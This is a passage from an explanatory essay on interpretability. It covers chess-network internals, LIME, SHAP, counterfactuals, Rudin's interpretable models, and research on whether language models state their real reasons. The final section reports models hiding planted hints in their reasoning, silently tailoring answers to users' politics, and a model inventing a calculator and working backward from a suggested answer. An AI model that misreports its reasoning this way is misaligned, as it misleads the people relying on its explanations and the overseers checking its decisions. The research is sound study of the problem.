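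They also cut the connection through which one attention head carried information from that square back to the square of the first move, which also made the correct move much less likely. Finally, probes could read the future move from the activations. The first two experiments changed the network's activity and observed the effect, so unlike McGrath and colleagues' probes, they show that the network was using the information about the future move.

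### Puzzles the network solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues skipped progressively more of the final layers of Leela's network. Their method, the logit lens, feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the output stage, which gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there. Stopping early makes the network much weaker. In their tournament, the full network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 2,268, compared with 1,117 when stopped at layer 11.

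Yet the weaker, shortened network sometimes found a solution that the full network missed. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 of them using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues. In every case, the full network gave the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the correct first move, so it could find the rest of the solution. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate.

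The network still looked ahead and computed the solution to the forgotten puzzles, but something later outweighed it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and got broadly the same results. The square of the future move still mattered, and probes could identify the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one position, cutting a single connection reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

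The network seems to have abandoned the correct moves because its late layers were more cautious. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. By Stockfish 8's formulas, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. This caution is probably sensible in most games, but it is a mistake in puzzles that require a queen sacrifice.

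Sandmann and colleagues then tested this idea by steering, which means adding a fixed adjustment to a layer's activations. They used ordinary positions to find the adjustment that would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite adjustment at layer 13. The network now solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, as it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random adjustments had much less effect.

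This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that caution explains all of them. With the same adjustment, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment did more than restore answers that earlier layers had found. Making a network less cautious should help on puzzles generally, since many of them require sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues say they have not identified the exact mechanism behind the caution, and they ran the steering and the other causal tests on only one network.

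Leela's training does not seem to have encouraged these mistakes. The network learns to imitate the results of the engine's own search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The complete engine also finds the solutions given enough search time.

### Why finding an algorithm does not settle the output

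The forgotten puzzles show that researchers can find a working look-ahead procedure inside a network and still not know how the network will behave. Similarly, if a researcher found units in the bank's credit network that correctly compute whether an applicant can afford the repayments, the network could still refuse applicants who can afford them, because the score depends on everything that reaches the last layer. Another part of the network, perhaps one that reacts to a short employment history, might outweigh the affordability units. To predict a refusal, the researcher would have to know what else contributes to that applicant's score and how strongly. Researchers also can't infer from a wrong answer that a network is unable to compute the right one, as Leela's missed checkmates demonstrate.

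The location of a computation can also change. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once, in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a skill level the user selects. Raising the level from 700 to 2,500 Elo, with all the weights fixed, shifted the attention-head activity behind these moves an average of 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. The shift is modest, but it means that researchers who map a computation under one setting have to check the map under others.

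### Asking a language model to explain the move

It would be easier to have a language model explain the engine's moves in words, without examining the network's internals. Language models write fluent chess commentary, but it is hard to tell whether an explanation captures anything beyond the position it describes. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) presents a test for this.

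They chose 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish 18, a much stronger successor of Stockfish 8, found one move that kept a modest advantage and another that lost it. Stockfish then played on from both moves to produce further positions. They showed the language model four positions that followed the good move and four that followed the weaker one, and asked it to propose a motif, a feature present in the first group and absent from the second. The model wrote the motif as a short program that returns true or false for any position.

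Press and Golubev ran the program on 24 positions that the model had not seen. Eight followed the good move and eight followed the weaker one. In the last eight, which they call nearby negatives, the player had made the good move but then lost the advantage through a mistake. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one test, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true of a nearby negative. The pawn happened to be there and explained little about why Black stood better.

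When Press and Golubev asked directly for explanations, Anthropic's language model Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. The best of the eight models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 17.3%. Fable 5's motifs included details such as White's queen being on d1 and Black's on a5.

Their own method, BinProp, first has the model collect general motifs. Over 100 rounds, the model proposes motifs as programs, and BinProp tests them on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. It keeps those that are true more often in winning positions and do not largely duplicate an earlier one. Being ahead in material, for instance, was true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a move, BinProp selects the motifs that best combine general usefulness with a good fit to the positions that follow, and a language model puts them into words. All eight models improved with BinProp, and Fable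 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest of any model. All eight also improved in Go, where Fable 5 went from 15.9% to 31.4%.

The score counts only the lowest of three accuracies, so 29.6% does not mean that the method explains about three moves in ten. A program that tossed a coin for every position would have accuracies near 50%, but the lowest of the three would average about 35%. Motifs can score below that because they tend to give the same answer for similar positions, so they may fail on all the nearby negatives together. BinProp is clearly better than asking directly, but its explanations still often miss what separates a good position from a similar bad one.

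Fifteen titled players, none of them grandmasters, also compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so the result is compatible with no preference. On questions where the players were unanimous, they preferred BinProp's 74.6% of the time, but the interval was even wider (48.4% to 94.7%). Players often disagreed about which explanation was better; two who judged the same question chose the same answer only 63% of the time.

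Press and Golubev acknowledge a more basic limit. The score measures how well a motif distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether the explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp never examines the engine's activations, so its explanations are post-hoc, like Kierulf's account of move 37, and may not be faithful. They may still help someone play better chess, but predicting whether the engine will make the same choice in another position, or checking whether its evaluation rests on a mistake, requires a faithful explanation.

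Explanations drawn from inside a network are not necessarily more useful. Press and Golubev compared BinProp with an earlier method that uses probes on Leela's network to pick out five relevant concepts, then has a language model write commentary around them. The earlier method scored 5.1% with Fable 5 as the writer. In one example, it correctly pointed to a knight in the centre of the board, but this was too general to explain the advantage. The test does not measure faithfulness, so it cannot show which method came closer to the engine's reasons.

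### Are game-playing networks beyond understanding?

Harari's "unfathomable" is now hard to defend as a general claim about game-playing networks. AlphaZero contains many concepts that human players already had, and grandmasters seem to have learned some new ones from it. The forgotten puzzles are stronger evidence, because Sandmann and colleagues formed a hypothesis about a class of errors, used it to intervene inside the network, and corrected most of them. That would be very unlikely if the network's workings were wholly inaccessible.

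The claim is better supported for single decisions. None of these studies fully explains, in terms a player could follow, what caused a particular move. They recover a concept, a step of look-ahead or a general leaning towards caution, and McGrath and colleagues describe their own results as "far from a complete understanding". The findings are also limited to what the researchers' tools can detect, such as concepts that a weighted sum can express or look-ahead in puzzles with one clear solution. Nobody knows how much of the computation these tools miss. The missing part could matter a good deal, since superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that human amateurs can beat.

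Chess is also close to an ideal case for researchers. They had the whole network, as many positions as they wanted, a vocabulary refined by players over centuries, and a search they could use to find the right move. A researcher studying the bank's network would have no comparable way to check whether its refusals were right. She could still use probes and steering, but it would be much harder to tell whether the network had overridden a correct answer, as Leela's did, or had never computed one.

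## How well do explanation methods account for a single decision?

The chess researchers examined a network from the inside. Data scientists in banks and technology firms more often use post-hoc methods, many of which only require running the model on chosen inputs. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are three widely used methods, and all of them apply to models that score or classify people from recorded data, such as income, debts or past arrests.

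### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which assumes that even a complicated model may behave simply near a particular case. LIME makes many variants of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text, or it can shift the figures in a loan application. It runs the model on every variant and counts those closest to the original more heavily. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs by minimising the squared errors, and gives the weights of those features as the explanation.

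The small network with two hidden units shows when this works. Its score was twice the amount by which income exceeded debt or, if debt was larger, the amount by which debt exceeded income. LIME would find weights of about 2 for income and −2 for debt for an applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.2, and about −1 and 1 for one with an income of 0.3 and a debt of 0.5. Each explanation is correct near its applicant. But if an applicant's income and debt are equal, half the variants have more income than debt and half have more debt than income. LIME would then fit weights of about 0.5 and −0.5, which are wrong for both halves.

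Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist where a model is highly non-linear near the case. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits the model there and reporting the result to the user. They also call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random choice of variants as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

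### SHAP: dividing up the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

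where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the score to expect when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is therefore the change in the expected score when feature i becomes known as well. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes, over every order in which the features could become known.

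Suppose the expected score is 50 with no features known, 60 with income, 40 with debt and 70 with both.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 50 = +10 | 70 − 60 = +10 |
| Debt first | 70 − 40 = +30 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +20 | 0 |

If the cut-off is 75, the bank refuses this applicant and could tell her that income added 20 points and debt added none. Debt changed the score by 10 points in either order, and its value is zero only because the two changes cancel out. But she would probably conclude from the bank's explanation that her debt had nothing to do with the score and that paying it off would make no difference.

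Acting on her conclusion could lower her score. The bank might give 55 to anyone with low debt, 70 to people with high income and high debt, and 25 to people with low income and high debt. If one applicant in three has high income, one in three has high debt, and the two are unrelated, the expected scores are exactly those in the example. Our applicant has high income and high debt, so if she pays off the debt and applies again, her score falls from 70 to 55.

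Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. First, the values and the average add up to the score (here 50 + 20 + 0 = 70). Second, a missing feature gets a value of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, its value does not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes the value function v as given, and that the choice of v affects the result.

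Suppose a bank's model gives a score of 70 to people with a high income and 40 to everyone else, and ignores postcodes. The two groups are equal in size and live in different postcodes. A high earner therefore scores 15 points above the average. To work out the expected score when only the postcode is known, an analyst could average over the incomes of all applicants, which attributes all 15 points to her income. If the analyst instead averages only over applicants with the same postcode, income and postcode get 7.5 points each. The first method shows which facts the model uses, while the second shows which facts carry information about its output. An applicant who suspects discrimination by neighbourhood needs to know which method was used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the second method but often approximate it with the first, by treating features as independent.

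### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and says that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Ideally the explanation describes the smallest change that would have been enough. In symbols, for an applicant x and a model f, it is the case x′ that

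minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = the desired outcome

where d measures how far apart the two cases are.

The perceptron that refused the first loan applicant had weights of 3 for income, −2 for debt and 1 for time in the job. Her total was 0, and she needed more than 0.5. She would have got the loan with an income of 0.57 instead of 0.4, a debt of 0.44 instead of 0.7, or a job time of 0.71 instead of 0.2. The change in income is the smallest of the three on these scales, but the bank chose the scales, and under another measure of distance the smallest change could be a reduction in debt or a small change in each.

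The bank can check a counterfactual, unlike the other two kinds of explanation, by running the model on the changed application. If the decision changes as predicted, the counterfactual is true of the model, even if nobody understands the weights. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time.

A true counterfactual can still be bad advice, because it holds everything else constant. If the applicant changes jobs to raise her income to 0.57, her time in the job drops to 0. Her total is then 1.71 − 1.4 = 0.31, and the perceptron rejects her again. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals, including realistic combinations of changes. The advice also stops applying if the bank replaces the model before she reapplies.

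### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one (84%) had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

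They then compared six methods: LIME, SHAP and four that use gradients. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. For a neural network trained on records of 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. The methods agreed somewhat more on which five features mattered most, but with only seven features, any two lists of five share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, and they disagreed severely on news texts. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches of the picture (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that worked with single pixels hardly agreed at all (0.001).

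Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the bank where paying off a debt lowers the score from 70 to 55, the SHAP value of 0 is correct as an average over orders, and a counterfactual that reports the loss of 15 points is also correct. In practice, it is hard to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers were either arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions that they did not know. A bank that runs several methods could give the applicant whichever explanation suits the bank. It can also manipulate explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

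### Explanations that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, depend on the model at all. The first test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. This erased what the network had learned, so the map should have changed completely. The second test compared maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

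Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the image, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps from the two methods that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A doctor might find such an outline of a tumour convincing even if the network had learned nothing about tumours.

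Later work narrowed this result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test in which the picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that use unmodified gradients, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, do respond to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and the classifier's maps changed substantially when the weights did. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network did with the highlighted area.

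### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

The loan applicant mostly wants to know whether her score would rise if she earned more or owed less. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and similar methods may answer such questions no better than random guessing.

If a model uses only one feature, such as income, that feature's SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose two such models both give an applicant 70 and both average 50, so the SHAP value is 20 in each. A slightly higher income would raise her score in the first model but lower it in the second, where the scores of people with very different incomes keep the average at 50. She cannot tell from the SHAP value which model is scoring her.

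The theorem has several conditions:

- The method must be complete, meaning that the values add up to the difference between the score and a baseline average. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each value depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP meets both requirements, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the case.
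- The baseline must include cases outside the range of changes the applicant is asking about.
- The possible models must be flexible enough to behave in either way near the applicant and bend further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

Under these conditions, if a rule for inferring a direction from the attribution is right with probability at least a for every model of the rising kind and at least b for every model of the falling kind, then a + b cannot exceed 1. Tossing a coin already gives a sum of 1. This limit concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP usually misleads people. Someone who knows more about the model, for instance that it is linear, can do better.

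Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approvals. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The first test treated a positive value as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. SHAP's definition does not guarantee this, but people do read the values this way.

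Their remedy is to run the model on many altered versions of the case. For ten features that may change together, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a meaningful sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. For a single feature, their formula gives about five runs. A bank can easily do this, so it has little excuse for answering an applicant's "what if" question with SHAP values. The applicant cannot do the same unless the bank lets her query the model.

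### What defenders can still claim

The best defence of these methods is that they find mistakes that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of messages outside its training data. But the explanation for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset and would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

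This use does not require the explanation to be reliable every time, because the data scientist can check the suspicion against the training data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as one signal among several for finding errors. It also proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make data scientists' work easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement produced by training is weak evidence that either is faithful.

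In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) studied whether people can act on explanations. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and listed 60 actions these participants would take using 12 kinds of information, such as calling a pharmacist about a recommended dose. One doctor said that seeing the variables a model used would mainly increase their trust in it. The list can help designers decide what to show, but it does not show whether the information is true of the model, and a false explanation might increase trust just as much.

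### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for serious decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Interpretable models are simple enough to follow from input to output. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation is automatically faithful.

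Many explanation methods build a second model that imitates the first. Rudin says that if the second model matches the first 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody knows which explanations to distrust. Even an imitation that matched every prediction could use different features. For instance, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal history alone. Since both are correlated with race in the data, an imitation could reproduce most of the predictions from race, and a defendant could be wrongly told that the model predicted his arrest because he is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of error when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

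Rudin goes too far in saying that explanations "must be wrong" because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. The argument holds for a second model meant to replace the first on every input. But a counterfactual that the bank has checked leaves out the rest of the model, so it is incomplete, but it is still true.

Rudin's main example is a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, it and the rule list have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes typing errors more likely. If clerks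 mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one.

CORELS finds its rules by minimising

the share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × the number of rules

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list of rules is hard in general because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

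The example is limited evidence about neural networks. Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model and that, according to its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts could replace a long, secret questionnaire with three public rules with no apparent loss of accuracy, but not that three rules can match a neural network trained on richer data. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that either system is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in prison. The rules do make it easier to object to their use, since anyone can see that the first one treats young men differently from young women.

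A readable model also helps the person who has to combine it with other information. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge reading the three rules could see at once that they leave out the seriousness of the crime.

### Where simple models keep up

Rudin claims that simple models usually match complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as income or number of arrests. The most relevant test is in credit, where the scoring company FICO ran a 2018 competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on this data. An additive model, which adds up a separate contribution for each feature, won a prize even though the rules called for a black box. Rudin was on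 the team that built it, so independent comparisons on other lenders' data would be more convincing.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Accuracy improved more when the team could read the models, because this helped them find and correct errors in the records.

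Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing and so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin instead proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities to classify the bird. She says such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they derive from. The comparisons actually produce the classification, but a user learns much less from them than from three rules, because a deep network computes the similarities and the user may not know what made two patches similar.

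Nobody has produced a short rule list that works as well on free text as a large language model. If a bank bases its decisions on applicants' letters as well as their incomes, an interpretable model might calculate the final score, while a black box still turns the letters into numbers. The applicant could then follow how the bank added up the numbers, but not how it derived them from the letter.

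Accuracy and interpretability therefore trade off on some tasks, but not in general. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems sensible, because the bank would have to measure what it gains from opacity instead of assuming that a complex model is better.

### Many equally good models

Rudin also expects simple models to do well because limited data often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to follow. The argument is plausible for noisy outcomes such as loan defaults, where no model can get very close to perfect. But a particular task may have no accurate simple model, and someone still has to search for one and test it.

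Explanations are also limited in what they can justify because many good models are possible, and they can disagree. Two models that each judge 80% of applicants correctly can disagree on up to 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. One might refuse our applicant while the other accepts her. Even networks with the same design can differ in this way, since training can start from different random weights.

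Even a perfectly faithful explanation of why a model rejected a loan applicant would not show why the bank used that model instead of an equally accurate one that would have approved her. The bank cannot justify that choice by accuracy, and it may have no better reason than that it trained this model first.

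## Do language models give their real reasons?

LIME and SHAP work from outside the model because a credit model produces only a score. A language model can also produce reasons. If a bank used one to assess loan applications, it could recommend refusing an applicant and add, in fluent prose, that she had been in her job for only five months. She would probably take this as the real reason. But the network produced both the recommendation and the explanation, and different things may have caused them. (People misreport the causes of their own choices too.)

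A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. An explanation written after the answer therefore cannot have affected the answer. A chain of thought, the working a model writes before it answers, can affect the answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. But the network may have determined the answer before it wrote any working, or something missing from the working may have influenced the answer.

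### Planting a hint

To test whether a model gives its real reasons, researchers usually ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that their hints included attributing an answer to an authority and arranging the options in a pattern that suggested the answer. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the hints.

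Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), but summaries of the results differ. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the same results as less than 20%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), most of them newer than those two. The 498 multiple-choice questions covered school and university subjects and graduate-level science. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. One said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and others that it was in the grading key or a stolen answer database. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about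 a third of the runs with a written hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged that its answer depended on the hint.

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint mattered more: models acknowledged the stolen database in 79.4% of cases but the supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

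These percentages vary between studies and judging methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, and Young thinks that more explicit hints, a different judge and changes to the model may explain the difference. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%, and no human labelled a sample to check which was more accurate. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence from the hint to report.

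The applicant would normally see only the model's final answer, which is much less informative than the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young infers that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. But the prompt asked them only to select one option, so the final answers may have left out the hint simply because they were short.

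### Hints that arrive with the paperwork

A bank's system would probably look up the applicant's file through a software tool, so an influential remark could be in an old email rather than in the question itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this kind of case on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and receives a cue about whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, and it either states the preference or implies it, for example through the user's browsing history.

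Gema and colleagues counted an answer only if it took a stance and the model had not committed to a firm position on the same question without the cue. They then measured how often the answer followed the user's preference without the chain of thought recording a decision to tailor it:

unrecorded tailoring = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose chain of thought records the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a record of the decision, the remaining 40% do not, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. V is stricter than Young's keyword search because a chain of thought that only mentions the user's politics does not count.

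On all 15 models, unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference arrived through a tool than when the same words appeared in the user's message. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, even though 11 of them rated the two versions about equally clear. An instruction to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and message on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring became more common for preferences in the user's message. A bank therefore can't assume that asking a model to cite its sources will make it disclose what influenced it.

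### False, incomplete and unnecessary reasons

A model that doesn't mention a hint it used has given an incomplete account, but its stated reasons may still have affected the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests count this incompleteness as unfaithfulness. They found that many chains of thought that fail a hint test are faithful by other measures, including over half of them in some models. They also found that a hint can affect the answer by changing the written steps, even if those steps never mention it. Models mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, when they could use more computation to answer.

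How a stated reason falls short matters to the loan applicant. Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing her is that she has been in her job for only five months, but her file also contains an unfavourable note from a branch manager. The bank can rerun her application with a longer time in the job, without the note, or with both changes.

| The stated reason is | Longer time in job | No note | Both changes |
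|---|---|---|---|
| False | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| Incomplete | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| True but unnecessary | Refused | Refused | Approved |

If the reason is false, the note alone caused the refusal and her time in the job made no difference. If it is incomplete, the model refused her because of the short job and the note together, so changing either would have prevented the refusal. If it is true but unnecessary, the short job and the note were each enough for a refusal, so waiting a few years before applying again would not help her. Rerunning the application with only a longer time in the job would produce a refusal whether the reason was false or unnecessary, so the bank would have to test the note as well. To do that, it would first have to suspect the note, and the model's explanation would give it no reason to.

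A model can also write whole passages of reasoning that don't affect its answer, even if every step in them is correct. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that chains of thought are often "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. It compared the reasoning in each pair after removing the statements of what the answer rested on. The remaining reasoning was still 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. For the other models, a reader who saw only the steps would have had trouble telling which conclusion they led to.

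*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without planted hints, although reasoning models did better than others. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues detected it through contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" with an argument for each. The 2026 paper adds cases where the chain of thought contains nothing false but omits an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do.

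### How a model adds 36 and 59

These experiments compare a model's words with its behaviour. Researchers can also compare its words with its internal activity, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a method called circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, made of 30 million "features" that more often correspond to a single recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the output, then discarded the weak connections. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about how the original model works. They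 tested it by suppressing or boosting features in that model and observing what changed.

For example, when the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although it never wrote the word.

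For 36 + 59, the diagram showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer as "near 92". The other dealt only with the last digits, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table to turn "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Together, the two results gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

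The last-digit feature was also active when nobody had asked for a sum. It helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but it developed its way of adding separately, as training adjusted its weights, so the two need not match. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers on a helix, a kind of spiral, and add them roughly as one adds turns of a clock hand. On a ten-hour clock, for example, moving 9 hours forward from 6 gives 5.

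The model's explanation of 36 + 59 came after its answer, so it could not have been part of the calculation. But Lindsey and colleagues also found misleading reasoning that came before the answer. They asked the model for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and added that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model's working gave the cosine as 0.8, but the diagram showed that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working changed to fit them. Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. When it needed the square root of 0.64, however, it did compute the square root of 64, as its working described.

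### What circuit tracing can and cannot show

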